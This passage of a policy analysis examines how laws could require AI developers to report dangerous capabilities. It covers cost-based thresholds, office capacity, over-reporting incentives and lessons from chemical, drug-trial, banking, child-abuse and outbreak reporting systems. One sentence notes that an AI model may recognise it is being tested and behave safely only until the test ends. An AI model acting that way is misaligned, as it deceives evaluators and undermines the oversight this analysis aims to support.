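p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. According to *The threshold model revisited*, Pauker and Kassirer developed the original model to find the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good.

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Any cut-off also reflects a view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, a 5% cut-off implies that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly. A "reasonable belief" standard set at 50% would therefore treat a missed bioweapon capability as no worse than an unnecessary report, a judgment few legislators would defend.

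If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the strict trigger does as much harm each year as 1,154 false alarms, and the loose trigger as much as 211. The loose trigger is better than the strict one whenever a miss is more than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm. But reporting all 192 results does even less harm, equal to 188 false alarms, because a result that doesn't set off the loose trigger still has a 0.11% chance of being dangerous, slightly above the cut-off of about 0.1% at which reporting is worthwhile.

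A rule that tells developers to report everything hardly needs a trigger, so its assumptions need checking. One is that a report prevents all the harm. Wynants and colleagues count only the harm that early detection avoids. In their ovarian cancer example, 95% of patients with undetected cancer die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is detected. The benefit of detection is therefore 80 and the harm of needless surgery is 5, so the cut-off is 5/85, or about 6%. A capability report also prevents only part of the harm, because attackers may already have a similar model. If it prevents a tenth of the harm, the cut-off rises from 0.1% to 1%. If nobody acts on reports, they prevent nothing, and no probability is high enough to justify one.

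The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the report leads to. If every report automatically delayed a model's release, a false alarm might cost 100 times as much, and the cut-off would rise to about 9%. Legislators who want early warnings should therefore not let a report stop a release by itself.

### When the office cannot investigate everything

The calculation also assumes that the twentieth false alarm of the year does no more harm than the first. That stops being true once an office has more reports than it can investigate, because each false alarm then takes time from a real warning. Wynants and colleagues make the same point about hospitals with long waiting lists, where needless referrals delay patients who need treatment.

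O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a government office would need $8 million to handle 100 to 1,000 capability reports a year, with $6 million for 15 staff at $400,000 each and $2 million for technology, outreach and training. They expected most reports to come from five to ten companies testing several capabilities about every quarter. Five companies filing five reports a quarter would produce 100 a year. Ten companies would each have to file 25 a quarter to reach 1,000, so the upper figure leaves ample room for reports from whistleblowers and independent researchers.

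Fifteen people work about 3,300 days a year between them, which allows roughly 33 days per report if the number of reports is at the bottom of the range and three if it is at the top. Such an office could handle the loose trigger's 22 reports, and even if all 192 results were reported, each would get about 17 days.

But no such office exists. The closest is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which received $10 million in fiscal 2026 for all its work, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. The UK's equivalent has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center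 for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as "tiny" and without a permanent leader.

A smaller office can reverse the ranking of the two triggers. Suppose it picks reports at random and investigates as many as it can.

| Reports the office can investigate each year | Real dangers investigated, loose trigger | Strict trigger | Reporting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
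| 17 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 192 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

The loose trigger does better than the strict one only if the office can investigate at least about 17 reports a year, or three-quarters of those it receives. Reporting everything does better than the loose trigger only if the office can investigate more than 180 reports a year. A legislature that writes a loose trigger and doesn't pay for staff could therefore get less warning than a strict one would give.

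### Crying wolf

Fear of penalties may also lead developers to report more than the law intends. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled this problem mathematically for banks, which must report transfers that might be money laundering.

In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect clue about whether the money is dirty. It then files a report or stays silent. The government sees whether the bank reported, but not the clue, and decides how hard to investigate. If it proves that an unreported transfer was laundering, it fines the bank. Reporting an innocent customer costs the bank only the paperwork.

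The bank's behaviour depends on the size of the fine:

- If the fine is small, paying it occasionally is cheaper than monitoring, so the bank does not monitor and files nothing.
- If the fine is moderate, the bank monitors and reports only the transfers that look suspicious.
- If the fine is very large, the bank reports every transfer, because even a reassuring clue leaves some risk of a fine.

Once every transfer comes with a report, the government learns nothing from a report. Prosecutions fall back to what they would have been without reports, and society has also paid for the monitoring and paperwork. Takáts calls this rise and fall the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue eventually falls as tax rates rise.

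The same thing could happen with capability reports. Suppose a report costs a developer $50,000 in staff and legal time, and an unreported danger has a 50% chance of leading to a fine. Reporting saves the developer money on average if the probability of danger, multiplied by half the fine, exceeds $50,000. In the worked example, a result that sets off the loose trigger has a 16% chance of being dangerous, and any other result has a 0.11% chance.

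| Fine | Reporting pays above | What developers report |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 50% | Nothing |
| $2 million | 5% | The 22 results that set off the loose trigger |
| $200 million | 0.05% | All 192 results |

H.R. 9477's penalty of up to $2 million a day could reach $200 million after 100 days without a report. Developers would start to report everything once they expected a fine of about $88 million, which is 44 days at the maximum rate. The bill's reasonable-belief standard gives them some protection, but a company's lawyers might still worry about how a judge would view a borderline test result after a disaster.

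Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would make a bank pay for the attention its report takes from others, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. The fee makes economic sense, but charging a company for a warning about a pathogen would be hard to defend in public. A flat annual levy would not have the same effect, because each extra report would still be free.

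His model also implies that fines for failing to report should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder and is more likely to discover unreported cases. Legislators usually do the opposite. The argument works only if the government does investigate harder, and a small office might not.

Capability reports differ importantly from bank reports because a developer can state the probability of danger, whereas Takáts assumes that a bank cannot convey its evidence briefly. Officials can then sort the reports by that probability, even if developers report every result. They could not rely on the figure completely, since a developer that wanted to hide a danger might understate it.

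The evidence that banks cry wolf is mixed. Takáts found that American figures up to 2004 fitted his model, but *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections in Italy led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

### A low bar for notices and a higher one for action

The cost rule can give each possible response to a test result its own cut-off, because each has its own cost if the model turns out to be harmless. The costs below are invented, with a miss still at 1,000.

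| Response | Cost if the model is harmless | Cut-off | Results that qualify in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the result | 1 | 0.1% | All 192 |
| Make a quick check | 10 | 1% | The 22 that set off the loose trigger |
| Investigate fully and warn defenders | 1,000 | 50% | About four that also fail the quick check |

This assumes, for simplicity, that each response can prevent the same amount of harm, but it shows why a law can require very little evidence before a short notice and much more before an emergency response. Developers could send the full set of results in a quarterly table and file a prompt notice only for results that meet the trigger.

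O'Brien and colleagues recommend something similar. They want an equivalent of the system the cybersecurity agency CISA uses to sort software flaws by the action each one needs, with labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". They prefer it to the better-known system that scores severity from 1 to 10, partly because those scores are subjective and do not always help people decide what to do.

Suppose officials do the quick check by reading the transcripts and questioning the testers, and they confirm 90% of the real dangers and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless results. Then 3.3 of the loose trigger's 3.6 real warnings would go on to a full investigation, along with 0.9 of its 18.8 false alarms.

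| | Strict trigger | Loose trigger plus quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Full investigations a year | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Precision of those investigations | 59% | 78% |
| Dangers not investigated | 1.15 | 0.56 |

The two-stage system halves the misses and needs slightly fewer investigations. If a quick check takes five working days and a full investigation takes 60, the two-stage system takes about 370 days a year, while investigating all 22 reports would take about 1,350. An office with time for only ten investigations, which did better with the strict trigger above, could do better with the loose one under the two-stage system.

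These gains depend on whether the quick check uses different evidence from the original test, and on who does it. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han describe how people facing a tight deadline can dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then work to justify that decision. A developer about to release a model faces the same pressure, so the government should do the check.

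Officials can also come under pressure, and O'Brien and colleagues wanted an office that no single party could influence too strongly. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the American testing centre, since renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

**Trusted reporters.** O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving companies, professional evaluators and known experts an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. Suppose the office also receives 500 reports a year from the public, of which one is real. Fewer than 1% of all its reports will then be real. If the office can examine 25 reports a year and picks them at random, it will find a real danger about once every four or five years. If it starts with the developers' reports, it will find an average of 3.6 a year. It will probably miss the one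 real warning from the public, though, so somebody should at least skim the remaining reports.

A standard form makes reports easier to write and compare. O'Brien and colleagues would include the evaluations the developer ran, the results and the planned safeguards, but leave out the model's architecture and training data, which thieves could use to build a rival.

The form also needs to define its severity levels. O'Brien and colleagues point out that "high" might mean about ten expected deaths to one person and 1,000 or more to another. If the probability cut-off for reporting a danger of 1,000 deaths is 0.1%, the cut-off for a danger of ten deaths is about 9%.

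The most urgent reports need a fast channel of their own. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. According to the most detailed public account, from 1979, any government official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it. That arrangement made it easier to raise a concern than to interrupt the President.

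### The inputs nobody knows

The 2% base rate is a guess, because nobody has counted the dangerous results among past evaluations, and people would disagree about which ones to count. The table shows what happens if the guess is wrong.

| Base rate | Reports a year, loose trigger | Precision, loose trigger | Precision, strict trigger | Loose trigger is better if a miss costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
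| 0.2% | 19.5 | 2% | 12% | 180 false alarms |
| 0.5% | 20.0 | 5% | 26% | 72 false alarms |
| 2% | 22.5 | 16% | 59% | 18 false alarms |
| 10% | 35.5 | 51% | 89% | 3 false alarms |

The case for the loose trigger is robust, provided the office can handle the reports. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the loose trigger does better even if only one result in 2,800 is dangerous, or about one every 14 years. At every base rate in the table, the loose trigger needs an office that can investigate about three-quarters of the reports it produces.

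The argument for reporting everything depends much more on the base rate. At a 2% base rate, it holds only if a miss is at least as bad as about 880 false alarms, and at 0.2% a miss must be as bad as about 9,000. The loose trigger's precision also varies with the base rate, from 2% to 51%, so an official needs some idea of that rate to judge how seriously to take a typical report. The number of reports is little help in estimating it, since the total barely changes between base rates of 0.2% and 2%, where nearly all reports are false alarms.

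The harm from a missed warning is even harder to estimate. It depends on how many people a capability could harm, how likely anyone is to use it and how much a warning would help. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that researchers struggle to translate benchmark results into a level of risk. Wynants and colleagues face a milder version of this problem in medicine, where reliable cost data are rarely available. They recommend asking people for the largest and smallest number of false positives they would accept to find one true case, and testing the whole range. Officials could answer that question without estimating the monetary cost of a pandemic. Choosing the loose trigger over the strict one means accepting about 18 extra false alarms for each extra danger caught.

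The triggers' sensitivity is also uncertain, partly because it depends on which levels of danger the tests detect well. Bova and colleagues model a scale of danger from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and tests that become much weaker above 6. In their less sensitive scenario, the tests have a 40% chance of never detecting that models have crossed the threshold. Their formula implies that lowering the threshold to 3 would cut this to about 15%, because more of the strong tests would then lie above the threshold. Their model assumes that tests never give false positives, so it can't show how many false alarms a lower threshold would add.

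A trigger works only if developers file the reports it requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other areas, such as adverse reactions to vaccines. If developers filed only half the reports that the loose trigger required, its effective sensitivity would be about 48%, compared with 70% for the strict trigger with full compliance.

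An office that investigates its reports will know within a year or two roughly how many are false alarms, but misses are far harder to find. Even if auditors re-examined every result that the loose trigger left unreported, they would need more than three and a half years for an even chance of finding one danger. The office would soon learn if its trigger was too loose, but the first evidence that it was too strict might be an attack. This is a good reason to agree with Hastings-Woodhouse, who recommends very conservative reporting thresholds while the science of testing is immature.

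## What reporting rules in other fields have produced

Regulators in other fields have collected warnings for decades, and their records can be used to check some of the reasoning above, which relied on invented figures. The chemical rule is the most similar to capability reporting, because a hazard found in a laboratory is enough to trigger a report. The other systems mostly collect reports of events that have already happened.

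| System | What triggers a report | Time allowed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical hazards (US) | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" of a substantial risk | 30 days | About 550 a year |
| Drug trials (US) | A serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may well have caused | 15 days; 7 if fatal or life-threatening | About 17,700 a year to one office |
| Suspicious transactions (US banks and other firms) | The bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" a crime | 30 days, or 60 if there is no suspect | About 4.6 million in fiscal 2023 |
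| Online child abuse (US platforms) | "Actual knowledge" of an apparent offence | As soon as reasonably possible | 36.2 million in 2023 |
| Disease outbreaks (worldwide) | A listed disease, or two "yes" answers to four questions | 24 hours after assessment | 196 countries, one event at a time |

### The chemical rule

Since January 1977, Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history by former EPA officials, links the duty to a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, and mentions vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver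 cancer in workers.

The standard of belief for reporting is lower than it looks. In *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), EPA explained that reasonable support for a conclusion "usually precedes the conclusion". It told companies not to carry out exhaustive assessments or weigh the chemical's economic benefits before reporting. Some companies had been finding serious effects in animals and then dismissing them by pointing to the rest of the evidence, and EPA wanted them to report the findings first.

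Whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less its likelihood matters. For cancer and birth defects, the fact that a chemical is on sale counts as enough evidence that people will be exposed to it. EPA also wanted reports on chemicals still in research and development, even if the company believed that nobody had been exposed. The same reasoning would require a report on an unreleased AI model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

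EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) also specifies whose knowledge counts, which the AI laws and bills leave open. A company obtains information when any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it does. In the hypothetical network break-in, the reporting period would start on 1 March if the tester understood the result, and on 4 March if only the colleague did. Employees who understand the information also have a personal duty to report it. A company can relieve them of that duty by setting up an internal procedure, under which it must tell them in writing whether it reported the matter and, if it did not, remind them that they may go to EPA themselves.

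When EPA proposed new rules on contamination in 1993, 49 companies and trade associations commented, asking for as many "bright lines" as possible. EPA's guidance used thresholds to exclude harmless findings and left the rest to judgement. Contamination at or below certain official safety levels needs no report, while companies should consider reporting contamination above a regulatory limit, depending on who might come into contact with it. The guidance also lengthened the reporting deadline from 15 working days to 30 calendar days and exempted findings that only confirm a well-established danger.

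### The audit programme of the 1990s

By 1991, EPA's enforcement cases suggested that companies were holding reportable studies in their files. Companies replied that the high fines gave them good reason not to look for them.

EPA offered a deal to companies that searched their files and handed over what they found. A company would pay $15,000 for each late study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million, and would face no further penalty for reporting those studies late. The original deadline was in October 1991, but EPA (1991) moved it to 28 February 1992 and allowed extensions for companies with many records.

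According to EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*, 123 companies took part in the amnesty programme, and EPA received about 10,500 notices through it. EPA received about 8,750 notices outside the programme from 1977 to November 2013, so more than half of the section 8(e) notices in that period came from the amnesty.

The programme shows that companies had kept a great deal of relevant material in their files for up to 14 years, despite a duty to report on reasonable evidence and heavy fines for failing to do so. EPA's counts don't show how many of the 10,500 studies described a real danger that the agency did not know about. A company handing over only animal studies reached the $1 million cap at its 167th study and paid nothing for any after that, so a large company had no reason to sort its files carefully.

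EPA planned a second phase for data on contamination but abandoned it. Its original guidance on contamination had been unclear, and companies objected to paying for past failures to meet the very different guidance that replaced it. EPA agreed to apply the new guidance only from then on. A law on reporting AI capabilities could run into the same problem if regulators defined its terms years after the duty to report began.

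### What EPA does with the notices

EPA had received 25,222 initial notices by mid-December 2025, according to its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request*. From 2022 to 2024 it received an average of 552 a year from about 35 companies, or about 16 each. The agency estimates that a company spends about 49 hours on each notice, at a cost of roughly $5,000. Most of that time goes to managers evaluating the data.

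EPA spends about $500,000 and nearly 4,000 hours a year on the notices, or about seven hours per notice. Staff screen each notice, decide whether it deserves a closer look and pass it to other offices that might need it. A notice does not by itself lead to regulation. Many companies have told EPA that they changed labels, warned workers or customers, ran more studies or stopped production after finding the problem they reported.

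EPA fell behind even with this modest load. In October 2025, it announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 submissions, which had been growing for four years (EPA, 2025). That is over five years' worth of initial notices at the recent rate, though the figure may include follow-ups. Yet the supporting statement describes all incoming notices as reviewed "shortly after receipt". The announcement was also political, crediting the Trump administration with the improvement, but an agency has little reason to invent its own backlog.

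Nearly a third of the submissions in the backlog, 920 in all, were of high interest to some part of the EPA. This is the closest thing to a measure of report quality for the chemical system, but it measures relevance to the agency's current work, which is a weaker test than whether the chemical turned out to be dangerous.

The main guidance documents are also more than 20 years old, and companies including 3M told EPA that parts of them were confusing or out of date. One gap is newer test methods, which EPA plans to address. A new draft was due for public comment in 2026. AI evaluations change much faster than toxicology, so guidance on capability reports would need revising every year or so.

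### PFOS and PFOA

The rule's best and worst results involve two closely related chemicals. One is PFOS, which was used in stain repellents. In the late 1990s, EPA learned from section 8(e) notices that PFOS caused unusual and serious effects in animals, lasted a very long time in the environment and was present in people and wildlife around the world. As Auer and colleagues describe, the American manufacturer voluntarily stopped making it after talks with EPA. EPA later restricted about 270 related chemicals.

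EPA accused DuPont of repeatedly failing to report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. The earliest information dated from 1981. EPA (2005) announced a settlement covering eight counts, seven of them under section 8(e), involving human health, contamination and animal studies. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The company admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. By then, scientists had found PFOA in the blood of 95% of the Americans they tested.

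The penalty was the largest of its kind that EPA had ever obtained, but it came to only about $430,000 for each year since 1981. At H.R. 9477's maximum rate, a developer would owe more than the whole penalty after six days. EPA said the settlement sent "a strong message". The Center for Public Integrity reported that DuPont later paid another $3.3 million over further failures to report possible health risks.

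The 1991 amnesty evidently did not lead to disclosure of the 1981 information, which was still at issue in 2005. A file search can produce only what a company is willing to classify as reportable. EPA obtained the information behind four of the eight counts only after it had started its case, so the investigation uncovered more than the reporting duty had. Years later, EPA used information from the case for orders about drinking water.

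### Safety reports from drug trials

A company testing a new drug must quickly tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious, unexpected reactions. This can be difficult in cancer trials, for example, because many of the patients are very ill and some will have heart attacks or infections whatever drug they take. A single heart attack is almost no evidence about the drug, but 12 among patients taking it, compared with four in an equally large comparison group, would be worth knowing about.

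For years, companies reported the single cases anyway. On 29 September 2010 the FDA published a rule to stop this, and it took effect in March 2011. According to CTTI (2021), a public–private partnership on clinical trials, the rule means that companies should not send urgent reports on individual cases if there is little reason to believe the drug was the cause. The rule lists the kinds of evidence that justify a report. One case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as some kinds of liver injury are. One or more cases may be enough if the event is rare in the patients concerned but has no known link to drugs. For common events, the company has to compare how often they occur in the treated and control groups.

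The new wording did not solve the problem. According to RAPS's *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative*, FDA reviewers took a random sample of 160 urgent reports from 2015, more than four years after the rule took effect, and found that only 22 (14%) were useful. The rest were uninformative or failed to meet the criteria. Given the sample size, the true share of useful reports was probably between 9% and 20%. The number of reports had not fallen either.

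FDA medical officer Meredith Chuk said the agency's cancer office received an average of 17,686 reports a year between 2006 and 2014, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*. If 14% of them were useful, the office received around 2,500 useful reports a year among more than 15,000 others. Chuk said that real safety signals had become much harder to detect.

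Robert Temple of the FDA said companies kept over-reporting partly out of "anxiety over not reporting something", though he did not think this was the main reason (WCG, *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting Rule*, 2022). His colleague Jonathan Jarow complained that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often (Pink Sheet, *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*). The rule made useless reports improper but did not penalize them, while a company that held back a real warning could still face lawsuits and public blame.

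The FDA has since finalised guidance that revises its advice on comparing groups, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*. One aim is to let companies assess safety data with less need to reveal which patients received the drug, since revealing it too early can spoil a trial. The comparison is essentially an uplift trial with harm as the endpoint, and it shares the weakness of needing many cases before it shows anything.

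### Suspicious-activity reports by banks

American banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves criminal money, is meant to evade reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. The last condition covers a transaction that is simply unusual for the customer, if the bank cannot explain it. The law protects banks from liability to the customer for reporting and forbids them to tell the customer about the report.

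The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) counted about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports from banks and other financial businesses in fiscal 2023. Requiring reports based on suspicion and legally protecting those who file them produces roughly the over-reporting that Takáts's "crying wolf" model would predict, although his model concerns fines.

It is hard to establish how much of this material anybody uses. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that about 4% of reports at the median institution led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The figure comes from a group that wants lighter rules, and it leaves out a large part of the reports' value. Investigators search FinCEN's database by name or account number, sometimes years later, without contacting the bank, so a report that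 nobody reads on arrival may still help to convict someone.

Capability reports could work partly this way. A weak suspicion about one model might mean little until two other developers reported the same thing. But the office would have to keep the reports in searchable form, and a warning whose importance is recognized only in hindsight comes too late to help defenders.

The $5,000 threshold dates from 1996 and has since lost about half its value to inflation, so it covers more and more ordinary transactions. Capability thresholds would also go out of date, but within months. Reform of bank reporting has been slow. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that they did not have to document every decision not to report, which removes one small reason to file a report just to be safe.

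### Child-abuse reports to the CyberTipline

Online platforms in the United States must report apparent child sexual exploitation once they have actual knowledge of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that forwards them to police. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, most of them about users outside the United States.

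*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, draws on interviews with people at platforms, the National Center and law enforcement. Many of these reports correctly identify illegal images, but officers said they could not tell which to investigate first. Two reports may look the same until police investigate and find that one leads to a person who is abusing a child and the other to somebody who forwarded a shocking image in anger.

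Missing information causes much of this. Some platforms leave out details about the user or the offence. The form has a box for content that is circulating as a viral meme, but platforms often don't tick it. They may also fail to record whether an employee looked at the file. In parts of the country, police need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the platform has viewed, so this omission can delay them by days.

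A 2024 law extended how long platforms must keep evidence, from 90 days to a year, and added child trafficking and enticement to what they must report. The National Center also let platforms combine reports about a single viral incident, which helped bring the 2024 total down to 20.5 million reports. Combining would also suit capability reports, since a developer may find the same ability in several versions of a model within weeks.

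Precision is therefore an incomplete measure of quality, because a capability office could receive only true reports and still struggle if the only information in each was that a model had reached "High".

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations oblige countries to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of outbreaks that might become international emergencies. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. The instrument for deciding what to notify combines a list with a set of questions. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild-type polio or a new subtype of human influenza always requires a notification. For anything else, officials ask:

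1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough. The country must then notify WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment.

In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein and colleagues tested how consistently officials apply the rules for notifying WHO. In 2009 they asked the responsible office in each of 193 countries to assess ten fictitious events, and 74% responded. An expert panel judged the same events. For the five events the panel considered notifiable, a median of 82% of the responding offices agreed. For the other five, the median was 51%, so about half the offices would have notified WHO of an event that the experts thought did not need it.

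In the terms used for AI triggers, the instrument had good sensitivity and a high false-alarm rate. The study cannot show what share of real notifications is unnecessary, because the researchers wrote the events and probably included more borderline cases than officials normally see. The officials were also answering a questionnaire, without the pressure of a real notification. Haustein and colleagues recommended clearer definitions and more specific criteria.

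The structure would transfer well to a capability law, which could list a few findings that always require a report, such as a model completing a full attack on a well-defended network, and use questions for the rest. The questions might be whether the potential harm is severe, whether the finding surprised the developer, whether other developers are likely to reach the same ability soon, and whether defenders could act on a warning. For Claude Mythos Preview, the answer to at least two would have been yes by the time Anthropic began briefing its partners. The questions would also cover dangers not on the list, though if health officials are any guide, half the borderline cases would be reported.

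Some countries don't report outbreaks because a notification can reduce their trade and tourism, so the regulations also let WHO collect information from unofficial sources and ask the government to verify it. The government has 24 hours to respond. WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a local health commission's public statement, without a formal notification. A similar power would let a capability office ask a developer about a claim from an outside researcher, who would usually have no duty to report under H.R. 9477.

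### Why some systems flooded and others stayed silent

The FDA's 14% precision is close to the 16% of the loose trigger in the worked example, but the volumes are very different. The FDA's cancer office received more than 15,000 uninformative reports a year, while the loose trigger would produce about 19. The FDA's experience is therefore a good argument against low precision at high volume, but not against a loose trigger that covers a handful of developers.

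However, an agency can fall behind even when it receives few reports. EPA did so with a system that produced about two notices per working day. It responded mostly by improving sorting and routing, with better categories for incoming notices and automatic weekly emails to staff whose work they affect. An office for capability reports would need similar sorting and routing from its first day, because the people who can act on a biology warning work in different agencies from those who can act on a cyber warning.

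Rewording a trigger seems to affect reporting less than changing the penalty for late reports. When the FDA narrowed its criteria, companies kept reporting as before. In 1991 EPA kept its legal standard but changed the penalty for reporting late, and it received more notices through that programme than through all other routes combined between 1977 and November 2013. The comparison is rough because the FDA wanted fewer reports and EPA wanted more, and it may be easier to get companies to report more than to report less.

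DuPont and the governments that did not report outbreaks stayed silent because disclosure would have hurt them badly and they could hope that nobody else would find out. A broad definition or a short deadline does not remove that incentive. EPA's settlement with DuPont depended on information the agency gathered during its own case, and WHO relies heavily on news reports and other informal sources to learn of outbreaks.

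### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is the number of reporters. Thousands of banks file with FinCEN, and even the chemical rule brings in reports from about 35 companies a year. Perhaps five to ten frontier developers would file capability reports. Officials could learn each developer's testing methods and call its staff about an unclear report, which FinCEN's analysts couldn't do for 4.6 million reports. But if one cautious company filed half of all the reports, the totals would reflect its habits more than the state of AI.

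With so few reports, an office also couldn't check their quality the way the FDA does. At 22 reports a year, it would need about seven years to collect a sample of 160. By then, developers would have replaced the models several times, and the base rate would probably have changed. If the office instead relied on its first 22 reports and found that four concerned real dangers, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 39%, too wide a range to show whether the trigger is too loose.

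Reports of AI capabilities go out of date faster than reports of chemical hazards. A chemical that caused tumours in rats in 1985 still does, so a late report is still useful. After an AI capability is discovered, it may spread to other models, developers may add safeguards, or defenders may patch the flaws that made it dangerous. An amnesty that recovered 14-year-old studies was worthwhile for chemicals, but 14-month-old test results would be of limited use for AI, except to show which developers had not reported them.

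EPA puts non-confidential chemical notices online, where unions, researchers and rival manufacturers can read them and object. A notice explaining how a model helped to make a pathogen would have to stay secret, so an AI office would lose most of those outside readers. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave safely only until the test ends, a problem the chemical rule has never had to address.

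## How reporting duties affect what developers test and disclose

A developer partly controls whether it has anything to report, because it chooses which tests to run and how thoroughly to run them. Under H.R. 9477, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the reporting period starts when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a model has a listed capability. The bill doesn't require testing, so a developer that never checks whether its model can help with biological weapons will probably never have to report that it can. Chemical companies similarly told EPA in 1991 that high fines gave them good reason not to search their own files.

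### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this problem for ordinary consumer products. In the model, each firm sells a product that may cause harm, does not know how much, and can pay to find out. Consumers buy less of a product they believe is dangerous.

If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of firms that publish nothing, but they can't tell whether such a firm is hiding a bad result or never tested. A firm with a bad result therefore loses less by withholding it than by disclosing it.

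Compulsory disclosure leads firms to test less. They can no longer hide a bad result, so testing becomes riskier. Buyers also stop suspecting untested firms of hiding something, so firms face less pressure to test.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Their case for voluntary disclosure is that more firms test, so consumers learn about more safe products. That argument applies poorly to dangerous capabilities, because governments mainly need to know about unfavorable results, which firms in the model never volunteer. But even an undisclosed result can help the public if the developer responds by adding safeguards, so a reporting duty that led a developer to stop testing could leave the public worse off than no duty.

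Liability would not solve the problem either. In the model, the two rules become equivalent if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, even when they were not careless, because buyers expect compensation and stop caring about the risk. But no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so a government would still want to know about a dangerous AI model in advance.

### A worked example

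Suppose a developer would have to spend $1 million to test thoroughly whether its model can help someone make biological weapons. A clean result would be worth $2 million to the developer because it would reassure business customers. There is a 10% chance that the test reveals a dangerous ability, and reporting it would cost the developer $15 million in delays, legal work and lost sales.

With no duty to report, the developer gains 0.9 × $2 million = $1.8 million on average and hides any bad result, so it runs the test. A duty to report adds an expected cost of 0.1 × $15 million = $1.5 million. This lowers the value of the test to $300,000, and the developer skips it.

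The table assumes that developers obey the duty to report. The third row also assumes that legal protection cuts the cost of reporting to $5 million, and the fourth adds a $5 million fine for skipping the test.

| Rule | Most the developer would pay for the test | What it does with a $1 million test | Dangerous models reported, out of 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $1.8 million | Runs it and hides bad results | 0 |
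| Duty to report | $0.3 million | Skips it | 0 |
| Duty to report, with legal protection | $1.3 million | Runs it and reports | 10 |
| Duty to report and to run the test | $5.3 million | Runs it and reports | 10 |

A reporting duty alone produces no more reports here than having no duty, and the developer loses knowledge it would otherwise have had.

Real developers have other reasons to test, including pressure from their own staff and fear of lawsuits. In the example, any extra reason worth more than $700,000 would be enough to justify testing. The leading developers already test whether their models can help with weapons, so a reporting duty is unlikely to stop them altogether. It is more likely to discourage the most expensive tests. A $100,000 benchmark is worth running under every rule in the table, while months of expert red-teaming may not be. A regulator could therefore receive many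 test results without the most important evidence.

### Requiring the tests

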